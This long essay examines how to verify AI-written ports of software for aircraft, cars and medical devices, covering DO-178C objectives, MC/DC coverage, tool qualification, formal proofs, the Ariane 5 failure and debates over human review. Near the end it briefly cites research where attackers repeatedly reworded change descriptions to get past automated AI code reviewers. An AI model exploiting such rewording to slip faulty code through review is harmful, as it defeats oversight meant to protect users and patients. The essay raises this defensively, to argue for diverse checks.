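To find the faults that several similar reviewers have missed, a team needs a check with different weaknesses, even if it is worse on average. In the example with 1,000 faults, two reviewers miss 130. Adding a third similar reviewer who finds 80% of all faults reduces that to about 102. Instead adding a different kind of check that finds only half of all faults, but is as good at finding hard ones as easy ones, reduces it to 65.

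The compiler is one such check. *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) distinguishes universal properties, which every program should have, from arbitrary ones, which depend on what a particular program is for. Rust's compiler enforces universal properties such as memory safety in all safe code, and it applies the same rules from the first line to the last, whatever the comments say. But it doesn't check arbitrary properties, such as how hard a car should brake, and it can't track memory once it passes into a C library, as the pipe fault showed.

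Plausible explanations don't affect a proof checker's result either, and it can check any property that somebody has stated correctly. But the tools around it can have bugs. In *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, Regehr and Livinskii tested Alive2, which tries to prove that a compiler has optimised a function correctly. False alarms are fairly easy to find, because somebody investigates every alarm. To look for missed alarms, they generated random functions, changed each one slightly, ran both versions and kept the pairs that gave different results. If Alive2 accepts such a pair as equivalent, it has a bug. A team could test its AI reviewers in the same way, using ports that are known to behave differently from the originals.

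Differential testing also tends to miss different faults than an AI reviewer does, because running a program doesn't require understanding it. It finds a misplaced constant as easily as an error caused by a subtle misunderstanding, provided that a test input reaches the fault.

Human experts are the most expensive check, and Knight and Leveson's results suggest that they make mistakes in many of the same difficult passages as everyone else. Their advantage is knowledge that isn't in the code. A brake engineer may know that a sensor gives absurd readings when wet, a case neither the port nor the original handles. The engineer should probably read the code before seeing any AI comments, because the experts in Tufano and colleagues' experiment looked mainly at the places the AI had flagged. An engineer can review only a few hundred lines a day, so those should be the lines where a mistake could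 hurt someone, which in most ports are a small part of the whole.

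## What safety standards require of AI-written code

Makers of aircraft, cars and medical devices can't decide entirely for themselves which lines of code engineers should review, because safety standards require them to assess how much harm a failure could do and to collect evidence in proportion. The most detailed standard is aviation's DO-178C. It dates from 2011, long before AI agents could port a program, so an AI-written port has to meet the same objectives as code that people wrote.

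EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, recognises DO-178C in *AMC 20-115D* (2017) as one acceptable way to comply with European airworthiness rules. DO-178C is not a law, and a company may propose another way if it provides an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves it. *AMC 20-115D* doesn't mention AI tools.

Official documents about AI often cover products that contain AI, but a port written by an AI is usually ordinary code with no AI in it. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI systems that run in a car, such as one that recognises pedestrians. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, issued draft guidance in January 2025 on devices that contain AI. LeVasseur's certified robots and patient monitors aren't a clear precedent for AI-written ports either.

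### From danger to evidence

Under DO-178C, engineers assign software a level from A to E based on what would happen to the aircraft if the software's function failed. A level A failure could destroy the aircraft and kill many people, while a level E failure has no effect on safety. The objective counts in the table come from Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) lists the coverage requirements for the previous edition, DO-178B, and DO-178C kept them.

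| Level | Effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent checker | Code coverage required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic | 71 | 33 | statements, decisions, MC/DC |
| B | hazardous | 69 | 21 | statements, decisions |
| C | major | 62 | 8 | statements |
| D | minor | 26 | 5 | none |
| E | none | 0 | 0 | none |

Catastrophic failures should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Testing can't demonstrate such a rate, so safety standards set objectives for the team's work instead, such as having a test for every requirement.

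Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, report no deaths attributed to software that failed to implement its requirements since DO-178B appeared in 1992. That count excludes accidents in which the requirements were wrong. They also report that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on all other development work. At that ratio, an AI that did all the other work for free would save only an eighth of the total cost.

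### Requirements, code and tests

Under DO-178C, a team writes high-level requirements, which describe what the program must do, and low-level requirements, which describe what each function must compute. The team must be able to trace every requirement to code and all code to a requirement. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from car software, in which REQ_ENG_001 requires the engine speed to stay between 800 and 6,000 revolutions per minute. A line in one function rejects any value outside that range, and a comment above the function cites the requirement, so a reviewer can find the code from the requirement or the requirement from the code.

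An agent that works only from the original code can produce a correct port with no links between its code and the requirements. If it splits one function into three, somebody has to work out which requirement each serves. Code that serves no requirement counts against the team even if it seems harmless.

The tests have to come from the requirements too. The team runs them, measures which code they reached, and investigates any code they missed. It may not cover the missed code by writing tests based on the code itself. Hayhurst and colleagues quote the official explanation that such tests can't reveal a requirement nobody implemented, and that people who write them tend to accept whatever the code does as the expected result.

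This rules out some of the evidence that AI agents produce most easily. The tests that Arvinte and Cornelius had Claude write to reach every branch of a library were useful for porting, but they wouldn't meet this objective. A comparison with the original wouldn't meet it either, because the expected results come from code. Both can still find faults. If the original is already certified, its requirements and tests should exist, and the team can run those tests on the port.

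Keeping requirements and code apart takes some care when an agent writes the tests. An engineer at AdaCore, which sells tools for safety-critical software, had an agent write requirements for an existing C++ service and then write tests from those requirements. The engineer hadn't told the agent not to read the C++ code, so it did, and it used what it found to write the tests.

### Modified condition/decision coverage

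At level A, the tests must achieve modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. A decision is a complete true-or-false expression, and a condition is one of its elementary parts. MC/DC requires the tests to use every entry and exit point, to make every decision and every condition both true and false, and to show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. In the strictest form, there must be two tests for each condition cᵢ that agree on all the other conditions and give different outcomes:

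D(…, cᵢ = true, …) ≠ D(…, cᵢ = false, …)

Thrust reversers help an aircraft slow down after landing and can be disastrous in the air. A simplified controller might contain this decision:

```c
if (selected && (weight_on_wheels || wheels_spinning))
    deploy_reversers();
```

Three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC.

| Test | Selected | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Deploy? |
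|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the pilot has selected the reversers, so they show that this condition can change the result on its own. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the weight on the wheels, and tests 3 and 4 for the spinning wheels.

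Suppose a port leaves out `wheels_spinning`. It passes tests 1 and 2, which together achieve full branch coverage, but fails test 4. A port that instead has `&&` where the original has `||` fails tests 1 and 4.

MC/DC generally needs at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n conditions, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues cite a count of the decisions in five pieces of avionics equipment, where two decisions had at least 36 conditions each. At 100 tests a second, testing every combination of 36 conditions would take about 22 years, while MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests.

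Coverage measured on the port can reveal code that shouldn't be there. The port of `magnitude` that returns 7 for the lowest number has a special branch for that number. The inputs −5, 3 and −1 fully cover the original but never enter that branch of the port. The team would then have to look for a requirement that justifies the branch, and would find none. Coverage would not reveal the fault in the release build of `x.abs()`, because its source has no branch to leave uncovered. MC/DC also doesn't check constants, so it could easily miss a limit of 64 that should be 2,048.

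Tests that reach every statement in the source code may reach 75% or less of the compiled code, according to an estimate cited by Hayhurst and colleagues. At level A, the team must separately verify any compiled code that it can't trace directly to the source. In a Rust port, that would probably include the range checks that the compiler adds to array accesses.

### Time and memory on the real processor

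The port also has to finish on time and fit in memory. Suppose a controller must complete each round within 10 milliseconds and the original code never needs more than 7. A port that takes 1.5 times as long could need 10.5 milliseconds and miss the deadline. At least one of the interpreters that Wang and colleagues ported took more than 1.5 times as long as the original.

Timing the port in tests isn't enough, because the tests may miss its slowest possible run. According to Moy and Ledinot, Airbus uses analysis tools on the compiled program to compute upper limits on its running time and on the size of its stack, the memory that functions use while they run. These limits depend on the compiler and the processor, so a team can't reuse the original program's figures for the port.

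EASA lists foreseeable sources of error that designers should deal with before anyone reviews the code. They include arithmetic overflow, stack overflow, division by zero, poor handling of interrupts and allocating memory while the program runs. Language models may introduce the last of these when they port code, by replacing a fixed array with a growable list. EASA recommends choosing a protection for each source of error and writing it into the requirements. The requirements for `magnitude` would then state what should happen on the lowest number, instead of leaving the translator to choose between a panic and a negative result.

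### When a tool needs qualification

Tool qualification is the evidence that a tool works well enough for people to rely on its output without checking it. A tool needs qualification if a team uses it to skip, shorten or automate a step that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output. DO-330, a companion document, describes the work involved. Qualification has five levels, of which level 1 is the strictest. The levels in the table come from EASA's guidance.

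| Use of the tool | Software level A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| It checks the software, and the team drops other work because of the result | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| It checks the software and replaces only that check | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If nobody verifies the result, a language model that ports level A software would need qualification at level 1. Rapita Systems notes that this requires testing close to that of level A software itself. It's hard to see how today's models could qualify. Nobody can trace a requirement to a group of numbers inside a neural network, and AI companies replace their models every few months, so the qualification would have to be revisited each time.

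If the team fully verifies the port, however, the model needs no qualification. Aviation already treats most compilers this way. A compiler can introduce faults into every program it translates, but Moy and Ledinot say the effort usually deters companies from qualifying one. Companies instead rely on testing the compiled program and examining any code in it that they can't trace to the source.

Assurance then depends on the checks. One such check is a script that runs the original and the port on the same inputs. An engineer can investigate every difference the script reports but cannot notice the ones it misses, so the script needs qualification if it replaces a required check. Hassnain found checks that compared nothing, and having to demonstrate that the script worked might have exposed them.

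The same applies to AI reviewers. A person can confirm or dismiss each fault that Claude reports. But if the team skips reviewing some code because Claude found no faults in it, the team is relying on output that nobody has verified. So an unqualified AI reviewer can add to the required reviews but can't replace them.

Proof checkers look much more promising. NASA's *DO 330 case studies* examine tools that record each proof as a certificate, which a separate program can check. The team could then qualify the checker instead of the far more complicated tool that found the proof. Rocq's kernel checks R2C2's proofs in the same way, but qualifying it alone wouldn't be enough, because R2C2 also relies on models of LLVM and library functions.

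Vendors are building products on this division of labour. AdaCore's GNAT Foundry combines AI-written code with links to requirements and proofs in SPARK, a language designed for such proofs. The company's post *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* (26 November 2026) promises that Foundry "proves every line", a phrase that doesn't specify which properties are proved.

### What a proof can replace

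DO-333, the supplement on formal methods, lets a team replace some tests with proofs. Each proof has to cover a requirement, and the team must justify every assumption, such as the range of a sensor. If the proof is about the source code, the team also has to show that the proven property still holds in the compiled program.

Measuring coverage makes no sense for a proof, since no tests run. According to Moy and Ledinot, DO-333 replaces it with four activities:

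- Confirm that a proof or other evidence covers each requirement completely.
- Check that the requirements are complete, so that they specify an output for every input condition.
- Show that no output depends on an input it shouldn't depend on.
- Look for code that serves no requirement.

Airbus has used proofs in place of some unit tests for software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. An engineer writes the low-level requirements as preconditions and postconditions, another step produces the C code, and a tool tries to prove that each function meets its requirements. Engineers then analyse the compiled code to check that the proven properties still hold. They still test the complete program, including its timing and use of the hardware. Even with this extra work, proof took less effort than unit testing, partly because the tool can rerun the proofs after every change.

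Dassault Aviation tried proofs on the flight-control software of its Falcon business jets, in units of about 50,000 lines. Engineers had been arguing by hand that abnormal inputs couldn't violate a few hundred internal conditions, because tests for this were expensive and inconclusive. One analysis tool proved about 85% of the conditions, and a different kind of proof dealt with the rest. The units are much larger than the programs in R2C2's experiments, but the proofs concern specific properties of one program rather than the equivalence of two programs.

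In *DO-333 Case Studies*, Cofer and Miller use three proof methods to show what the evidence could look like for a flight guidance system. They don't present the work as a complete certification.

A proof that a port refines its original doesn't fit DO-333 so neatly, because it compares two programs and mentions no requirement. It can still be part of an argument. If R is the set of behaviours that a requirement allows, then

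Beh(port) ⊆ Beh(original) and Beh(original) ⊆ R ⟹ Beh(port) ⊆ R

The conclusion is only as strong as the evidence that the original meets R, and for most certified software that evidence comes from tests. A team would have to persuade the regulator to accept this reasoning. Airbus did something similar when it began using proofs under DO-178B. The standard had no rules for proofs, so Airbus worked out an alternative with the authorities.

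### Where a person has to read the code

DO-178C requires reviews and analyses of the source code to establish that it meets its requirements, fits the design, follows the coding rules and is consistent. A person doesn't always have to do this. LDRA, which sells tools for these checks, summarises the independence rule in *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification* as requiring that someone other than the developer perform the check, or that a tool do so to an equivalent standard. The checker doesn't have to work for a different company or even a different department.

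A few tasks are harder to do without people. For the objectives that require independence, the person who writes tests from low-level requirements can't be the one who wrote the code. DO-333 requires the search for code without a requirement to use "review or analysis (other than formal)", so a proof tool can't do it. At Airbus, people separately review the code for unreachable sections and check that the formal requirements specify every output. When a team uses an unqualified tool for a required check, somebody has to verify the tool's output.

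DO-178C therefore does not explicitly require full human review, but a team will end up reading most of the port unless it has qualified tools for all these objectives.

When an agent writes the code, it's unclear who counts as the developer. The cautious approach is to treat the engineer who instructs the agent as a developer, who can't also be the independent checker. Many AI-written changes on GitHub would fail this test because their only reviewer was the person who started the agent. LDRA explains that independence should keep one misunderstanding from affecting both the code and its verification, so a second copy of the same model is also a doubtful checker.

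### Cars and medical devices

*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* distinguishes standards that prescribe methods from those that set objectives and let developers choose the methods. DO-178C mostly sets objectives. ISO 26262, the standard for cars, is more prescriptive about methods, while IEC 62304, for medical devices, leaves more of the choice to the manufacturer.

| | ISO 26262 | IEC 62304 |
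|---|---|---|
| Grades | ASIL A to D, with D the strictest | class A to C, with C the strictest |
| Basis for the grade | severity, how often the situation occurs, and whether the driver can control it | how badly a failure could injure someone |
| Checking the code | a table of methods, each with a strength of recommendation | the manufacturer chooses methods and acceptance criteria |
| Code coverage | MC/DC highly recommended for ASIL D | no fixed measure |
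| Tools | three levels of confidence | no qualification levels |

For ASIL B and above, ISO 26262 highly recommends inspection, in which people read the code. A company can use other methods if it explains why they achieve the same aim. The standard also requires people with some independence to review important safety documents, but they don't have to read all the code. One recommended method is to run a design model and the code generated from it on the same inputs and compare the results. This is similar to comparing an original program with its port, although the original program isn't a design model.

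The rules for tools again favour checking the output. Under ISO 26262, the team assesses whether a tool's error could affect safety and how likely they are to catch it. If later checks would very probably catch the error, the tool needs no qualification.

Companies can work out much of the compliance argument in advance. NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262* matches each step of the company's process for SPARK code to the clauses it satisfies. A company could prepare a similar document for ports, and its engineers would then have to show that they followed the process.

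IEC 62304 requires manufacturers to verify each unit of class B or C software and record the results. Verification can include code review, but the standard doesn't require anyone to read every line. An infusion pump whose failure could kill a patient belongs in class C, unless safeguards outside the software reduce the risk. A manufacturer that wants to rely on comparison or proof for such a pump has more freedom than an aircraft maker, but less guidance on how much of either would be enough.

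### An AI assistant at a car supplier

Many teams also have to follow a coding standard. MISRA, which began as a British motor industry project, publishes widely used rules for C and C++ that forbid risky constructs. In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Umer (2025) asked five free chatbots for C++ checksum code that fully complied with these rules. Each program had 52 to 69 lines and 13 to 67 violations. DeepSeek's had the fewest violations but didn't compile. When Umer pointed out one violation in ChatGPT's code, the chatbot fixed it. Those models are now old, and most of the violations were technicalities about data types that a checking tool finds at once.

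In a later study, published in October 2026, Zinovyeva and colleagues tested an AI assistant with engineers at AUMOVIO, a German car supplier. The assistant writes and edits new C and C++ functions, so the study isn't about ports, but the code was for real vehicles. Its three tools are called generate, edit and verify. Developers can run the verify tool themselves on any code, because the researchers didn't want to leave it to the AI to decide when its work needed checking.

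Nine developers used the assistant on their own projects for two weeks and then answered a survey. Four named verify as the tool they used most, and three named each of the others (some named more than one). The margin is tiny, but some developers also ran verify on human-written code. Four of the nine used the assistant daily and four rarely.

The developers didn't fully trust the output. One said it always followed the coding rules, five said it did most of the time, two said sometimes, and one said never. Yet the best model's C code averaged 1.22 rule violations per function in the automatic count, compared with 2.45 for production code written by AUMOVIO's engineers.

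The developers' caution seems justified, because the checker looks for patterns in the text, such as a test for a null pointer before each use, whether or not the code needs them. An engineer may leave that test out because the calling function has already done it, which the checker can't detect. The AI adds tests everywhere, which improves its score but takes up memory and makes worst-case timing harder to analyse. On the C++ coding rules, which depend more on the company's own conventions, the engineers did better than every model.

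The researchers didn't measure whether the AI-written functions compiled or gave the right results. They write that qualified engineers need to review everything the assistant produces.

### Ariane 5

Code can cause a disaster even when it behaves exactly as it always has. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. Its navigation system reused software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

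One routine converted a 64-bit number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The value always fitted on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity about five times as fast, and the conversion overflowed. The programmers had protected four of seven such variables but not this one, partly to save processor time and partly because they had concluded it couldn't grow too large.

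The overflow stopped the main navigation computer. Its backup, which ran the same software, had failed in the same way a moment earlier. The main computer then sent diagnostic data, which the flight computer processed as real measurements, and the rocket swerved until it broke apart. The routine that failed had no use after lift-off and kept running only because Ariane 4 had once required it to.

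A perfect port of Ariane 5's software to another language would have failed in the same way as the original. Comparing the two versions would have found no difference, and a proof that they were equivalent would have been valid. A proof that the conversion never overflowed could also have been valid if it assumed Ariane 4's range of velocities. The inquiry found that nobody had tested the navigation system with Ariane 5's expected flight path, a test that would have exposed the fault before launch.

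Aviation rules cover this kind of reuse. DO-178C, as reproduced in the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), has separate sections on moving software to a different aircraft and on changing its development environment. When a company modifies approved software, EASA requires a change impact analysis, in which the company examines every change to the tools, the processor, the inputs and outputs, and the requirements, and decides what to verify again.

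A port to Rust changes at least the language and the compiler. If a company also moves to a new processor or vehicle at the same time, a difference in behaviour could come from any of these changes. It would be safer to get the port working on the old processor and vehicle first, then analyse the move separately. For Ariane 5, that analysis would have had to include the highest horizontal velocity the new rocket could reach while the old routine was still running.

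## How much human supervision a port needs before deployment

Even in regulated industries, a team has some choice about how much of a port people read, and developers and researchers disagree about how to make that choice. Some want people to supervise the porting process instead of the code. Others want proof to replace reading. Some insist that a person approve the code, and others would let the amount of reading depend on how dangerous a failure would be.

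### Supervising the process

Anthropic sums up its advice on large ports as "Review loop results, not code". In this loop, agents write, review and repair code, and the developer corrects the rules that guide the loop instead of individual lines. People spend most of their time at the start, on the rulebook and the trial run.

The best argument for reviewing the translation rules is that an hour of human attention achieves more there than in the translated code. Bun's translation guide has about 600 lines, according to Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* A careful reader needs two or three hours to review it, and correcting one rule can improve hundreds of files, while correcting a line of code usually removes one fault. Line-by-line review also can't keep up with agents, according to 69% of about 200 developers in a survey reported by *From Delegation to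 Action Approval* (2026).

Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, asks why anyone should trust Bun's tests with a million unreviewed lines when they missed so many bugs in the Zig version. The question is fair, though Kelley may be biased, having created Zig and fallen out with Bun's developers. Willison (2026) also describes Zig's ban on contributions from language models as one of the strictest in open source. Part of the answer is that Rust's compiler catches many of the memory errors that the tests missed. AkitaOnRails (2026), defending the port in *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written*, argues that this lets people concentrate on what the compiler can't check, such as the boundary with C and C++ libraries. But the known regressions still support Kelley, because they got past the compiler, the tests and the AI reviewers.

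Correcting the process also works only if somebody notices a pattern. Once one `debug_assert!` had caused trouble, a new rule could deal with all the others, but the limit set to 64 instead of 2,048 was a single slip with no pattern to notice.

Many old programs lack the two things Gergely says the method also needs: an extremely robust test suite and an engineer who knows the program very well.

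### Replacing reading with proof

Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. The argument is mainly economic. For most software, bugs have cost less than the proofs that would have prevented them. The proof of seL4, the operating-system core mentioned earlier, took 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C, or about half a working day per line. Kleppmann wrote in December 2025 that such proofs were uncommon even for medical devices and aircraft, and predicted that AI would make them much cheaper.

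Each R2C2 port, about 13 lines long, cost an average of $2.91. An expert working at seL4's rate would have needed more than six days for each one, although seL4's proof is of a different kind. Kleppmann expects that people will eventually stop looking at AI-written code, just as they don't look at the machine code a compiler produces.

The comparison with compilers is weakest for safety-critical systems, whose makers sometimes examine the compiled code. Kleppmann also accepts that the difficulty moves to the specification, and considers this manageable. A brake-force formula is easier to specify than a whole program like Bun. In both cases, people still have to check whatever the proof leaves out, such as timing.

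### Requiring a person's approval

Mandl and Mandl (2026), in *AI-driven Software Development*, recommend that people approve AI-written changes, especially those affecting security, the program's architecture or live systems. They would treat such code like a contribution from an outsider, which a developer has to understand before accepting and remains responsible for afterward. They base this advice on a literature review and their own project experience, not an experiment.

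Liu, in *My Thoughts on Bun's Rust Rewrite*, gives the best reason for human supervision: "code you don't understand should not run in production". Liu argues that if a bug appears in such code, nobody will know where to start looking. Liu also argues that agents get individual functions right but miss constraints that span several functions and that only the original programmer knows. Suppose one function is safe to call only after another has locked a shared table. If nobody wrote that down, a port can break the rule even though both functions look correct.

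However, people can approve code without understanding it. If an engineer approves 50,000 lines in a week, the approval mostly establishes who is to blame if something goes wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that having a human approval step doesn't show how deep the review was or whether it ever changed a decision. In the survey of 200 developers, 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking agent code.

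### Matching supervision to the danger

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, propose that people approve two documents instead of the code. The first, a "verification contract" written before the program, lists what the team must demonstrate and what evidence it will accept. The second is a report that states, for each requirement, whether the evidence supports it and what remains unverified. Neither document gets longer as the code does. Riskier code should require more evidence, as it does under DO-178C. Tests for a function that controls access to private documents might have to detect every planted fault, while a few examples might be enough for a function that formats text.

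Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes a similar approach for banks. Kang argues that reviewing everything would use up the time that agents save, but that without any review a bank couldn't show its regulator that anyone had checked the code. The bank would instead sort each coding task by four criteria: how the regulator classifies the function, how close it is to customers, whether the bank can undo a release without harming customers, and how sensitive the data is.

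| Type of task | Example | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | changing the rules for approving loans | approves the plan before the agent writes code, then approves the release |
| Affects customers | updating the transfer screen in a banking app | approves the release |
| Internal | adding a field to a log | steps in if monitoring finds a problem |

Kang estimates that this would preserve 84% to 97% of the speed of AI coding, but the figure comes from a model and was not measured at a bank.

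A simple formula shows why supervision might depend on both the danger and the other evidence. Reading the code is worth its cost C if

F × d × p × H > C

F is the number of faults left after automated checks, d is the share of them that human reviewers find, p is the chance that a fault does harm before somebody corrects it, and H is the average harm. Good tests and proofs reduce F, and returning quickly to the old version reduces p.

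As a made-up example, suppose that 20 faults remain, readers would find half of them, and reading costs $500,000. If p × H is $2,000 per fault, reading prevents only $20,000 of harm and isn't worthwhile. If p × H is $1 million per fault, reading prevents $10 million of harm and is worthwhile.

Nobody knows F, so a team would have to estimate it from the checks it is deciding whether to trust. Teams can also put a task in the wrong category. Kang says to choose the strictest tier when in doubt, but the published procedure puts the question of customer contact before the question of doubt. A change to a customer-facing function can therefore get the middle tier even if nobody is sure how the regulator classes it. Kang also lets a bank relax supervision after 20 clean releases in a row if it meets other conditions. By the formula behind the rule of three, 20 clean releases are compatible with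 a failure rate of almost 14%.

A maker of safety-critical systems can't rely on this calculation alone anyway, because the standards require certain checks whatever the result.

### Finding and undoing faults after release

The case for reading less of the code is strongest when developers can find and fix the remaining faults before those faults do much harm. One way to do this is a staged release, in which developers give the new version to progressively larger groups of users and stop if something goes wrong.

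Bun's port went through such stages in the three months between the merge and the first stable release. At the merge, Sumner was confident enough to commit to the port but not to release it, so volunteers first tried a preview version, known as a canary. Claude Code was also an early user. Willison (2026) confirmed this independently by searching the installed program and finding the names of 563 Rust files. Meanwhile, a fuzzer ran Bun's parsers 100 billion times, and people reviewed the approximately 15 fixes proposed as a result.

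Releasing the port in stages helped, since the developers had fixed the first 19 regressions six weeks before the stable release, but more appeared afterwards. Liu calls the canary release a line of defence but no substitute for human review, and objects that Bun's users now bear the risk. Bun is a developer tool, so most users who encounter a regression lose only a little time.

A rollback, meaning a return to the old version, helps only after somebody has noticed the fault, and it doesn't repair what the software has already done. Kang accounts for this by treating a release as reversible only if the bank can undo it *without harming customers*. A pump's dosing code isn't reversible by that standard, however quickly the maker can reinstall the original.

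### Whether the checks fail together

If the checks miss different faults, a team can safely use less of any one check, including human reading of the code. Sion and April tested how much independence an AI tester gains from a fresh context or a different model. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write three small web services and tests for them. The services passed every hidden test, so they evaluated Claude's own tests on versions of the services with 46 planted faults.

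| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults detected |
|---|---|
| The agent that wrote the program | 85.1% |
| The same model in a fresh context | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5 in a fresh context | 85.1% |

The first agent often implemented a subtle rule correctly but didn't test it. For example, a payment service had to recognise a repeated payment by the same user even after the user logged in again. The program did this, but the agent's tests never detected a planted fault that broke this behaviour. A fresh copy of the model detected that fault and a similar one in 6 of 10 attempts.

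Using a model from another company added nothing in this experiment, although paddo's log of second reviews suggested that it can help. GPT-5.5 may have been the weaker tester, and the experiment can't separate that from the effect of changing models.

One fault affected all the fresh-context tests. The researchers' script couldn't run tests written in a certain common style, so it wrongly counted 282 tests as failures. An agent exposed the mistake by refusing to "repair" code that was already correct. If the script had counted those tests as passes, as some of the checks Hassnain examined effectively did, no agent would have had a reason to object.

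The description of a change can also influence AI reviewers. Zinovyeva and colleagues cite research in which attackers who kept rewording the description got past automated reviewers in every case tested. This is one more reason to add a different kind of check instead of another AI reviewer.

### Whether anyone can maintain unread code

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured how well people understand code they didn't write. Their 35 participants, who ranged from students to professional developers, wrote one short Java function alone and another with a chatbot. For a third function, they read only the description. The researchers then planted faults in all three and asked the participants to find them.

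| Code | Average time to write it | Faults found | Estimated time per fault found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-written | 24 min 41 s | 88.5% | 32.5 s |
| Written with a chatbot | 14 min 31 s | 80% | 41.6 s |
| Never seen before | – | 66.9% | 87.2 s |

A port that nobody has read resembles the code in the last row, where people missed a third of the faults. The chatbot itself did little harm, since it saved participants about ten minutes of writing and added only half a minute to their search for faults. But they were searching single functions they had just finished. The harm could be much greater in a large program that fails two years later. People may also not notice what they have lost, since 18 of the 33 who rated themselves gave the same score for both functions they had produced.

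Sumner says Bun's port keeps the structure of the original, so anyone who understands the Zig code should understand the Rust. Prisma, which runs the port on its hosting service, found the new code easier to contribute to than the old. Prisma also wants the translated code reviewed, and the awkward parts reworked in pieces small enough for a person to reason about.

Liu imagined a bizarre bug that appears after six months and that nobody can explain. More than six months have passed since the merge, and Bun's developers have fixed the regressions they listed. But agents write some of the fixes, so this is only weak evidence that people understand the code.

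Sumner's answer depends on having people who know the original. If they have all left, a faithful port is as hard to understand as the program it replaces. The port will also become less like the original as Bun's developers rework it into more natural Rust.

Some teams don't try to understand the code. A developer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) gives each bug to an AI, asks for a fix and reruns the tests. This works as long as the AI can fix the bugs. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a review of 76 practitioner sources, describes harm to maintenance and to teams' shared knowledge, but also presents AI as a possible way to rebuild understanding. Before releasing a safety-critical port, a team could test how well its engineers understand the code by planting a fault and timing how long an engineer needs to find and explain it.

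### Who answers for a fault

Kang holds that a bank is responsible for the code it runs, whether a person or an agent wrote it. Mandl and Mandl place responsibility on the developers who accept the code. But responsibility doesn't have to mean reading every line. *AI as Consumer and Participant* (2026) notes that safety-critical industries already accept uncertified tools if qualified people verify the output in an approved process. Whoever signs off on a port needs to be able to explain why the evidence was sufficient.

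These are arguments about who should be responsible for a fault, not court rulings. They don't settle how a pump maker and an AI company would share the damages if a port that no one had read injured a patient.

Kleppmann and Liu both observe that much of the harm from bugs falls on users rather than developers. Developers who decide how much to review therefore have an incentive to review too little. Bun's users can at least stay on the old version, but a patient doesn't choose the software in an infusion pump. That is a good reason to let outside rules set the minimum amount of review for the pump's software.

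### One port in two products

The following comparison is an illustration, not a standard. Suppose agents port a C library to 20,000 lines of Rust, 300 of them unsafe. The library reads tables of numbers from text files and calculates with them. A developer tool uses it to display how long each part of a program takes to build, and an infusion pump uses it to read the dose limits for each drug and calculate the flow rate.

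| What people read | Developer tool | Infusion pump |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | only those that the port deliberately changes | all those on doses, alarms and timing, together with a clinician |
| Specification | none beyond the tests | every precondition, postcondition and assumption |
| Translation rules | all | all, including a reader who didn't help to write them |
| Unsafe code | whatever an AI audit flags | every line, plus the safe code that it relies on |
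| Interfaces | the functions that the tool calls | every exchange of data with the rest of the pump |
| Differences found | those that agents can't explain | all, including inputs on which the original is undefined |
| Remaining code | a sample | all |

At 200 to 400 lines an hour, one person could read the whole port in 50 to 100 hours. The tool's developers probably wouldn't do this, but it would be a small expense for a pump maker. The reviewer should be someone who didn't instruct the agents. Searching for the word `unsafe` won't find everything that matters at the interfaces. AkitaOnRails explains that Rust lets programmers declare a C function safe to call, and the compiler doesn't check whether it is.

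For both products, machines would compile the port, run the original's tests (some withheld from the agents) and compare the two versions overnight on millions of inputs. Planted faults would test whether these checks catch errors. For the pump, the team would add tests based on the requirements, an upper limit on the port's running time on the pump's own processor, and a proof that the calculated flow rate never exceeds the drug's limit.

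Suppose the port can't distinguish a missing value from an empty piece of text, a fault Hassnain found in a port of libcsv. The developer tool shows a blank where there should be a warning. Somebody complains, and the developers restore the old version that afternoon.

The pump's original software refuses any drug whose maximum dose is missing, but it accepts deliberately empty text as "no maximum". The port treats a missing maximum as "no maximum" too, so if somebody forgets to enter a drug's limit, the drug has none. The proof wouldn't reveal this error, because no flow rate can exceed a limit that doesn't exist. A requirement-based test with a missing limit would reveal it, and the comparison or the person who reads the interfaces might.

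The releases would differ too. The tool's developers could use the port themselves for a few days, offer it to volunteers and then to everyone, and keep a setting that restores the original. If 5,000 volunteers each run the tool 20 times a day, a fault that affects one run in 100,000 will appear about once a day.

The pump maker would first test the port on a bench, with water and recorded infusions. The port could then run in hospital pumps alongside the original, with the original still in control. After that, it could control a few closely watched pumps that have a separate device to cap the flow. Fifty pumps that each give ten infusions a day would take an average of 200 days to show a fault that affects one infusion in 100,000. The maker could reinstall the original between infusions, but this would not undo a dose already given.
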